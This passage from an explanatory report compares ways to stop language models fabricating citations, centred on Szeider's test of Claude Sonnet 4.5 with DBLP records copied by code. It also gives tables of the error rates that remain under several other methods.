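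Ordinary code can also do all the copying in place of the model. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, connected Claude Sonnet 4.5 to DBLP, a database of computer science publications. The model searches for the paper and picks a record, and the code copies that record straight into the bibliography file. Szeider tested this on 104 deliberately vague descriptions, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", and ran the experiment three times.

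| Result | Web search only | Model searches DBLP and types the entry | Code copies the entry from DBLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Incomplete | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Wrong details | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

With web search alone, the model sometimes "corrected" an unfamiliar name, changing Ma'mon Abu Hammad to Manal Abu Hammad. Copying removed these errors but hardly changed how often the model picked the wrong paper. Clearer descriptions or a question to the user would probably make wrong picks less frequent. The method also needs a database that covers the field.

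The figures below show what users of each method still have to look for. They describe different tasks and errors, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | What remained |
|---|---|
| Permission to express doubt, closed-book (Naboulsi) | A fabricated citation in 11.2% of answers |
| Citing only supplied papers (*Paper Pilot*) | No fabrications in 168 citations |
| Commercial legal research tools (Magesh and colleagues) | A hallucination in 17% to 33% of answers |
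| Research systems for legal questions (Das and colleagues) | An unsupported claim in 8.3% to 48.3% of answers |
| Web search, then revision against a database (Rao and Callison-Burch) | An error or omission in 21.7% of references |
| Copying from a database (Szeider) | The wrong paper in 15.7% of cases and none in 1.6% |

For the student's question, code that accepts only database records would keep the Halvorsen and Pryce citation out of the answer, because no record of it exists. The code would also copy the details of Roediger and Karpicke's article correctly, and that citation would pass every existence check. But the article has nothing to do with handwriting, so someone still has to check it against the claim.
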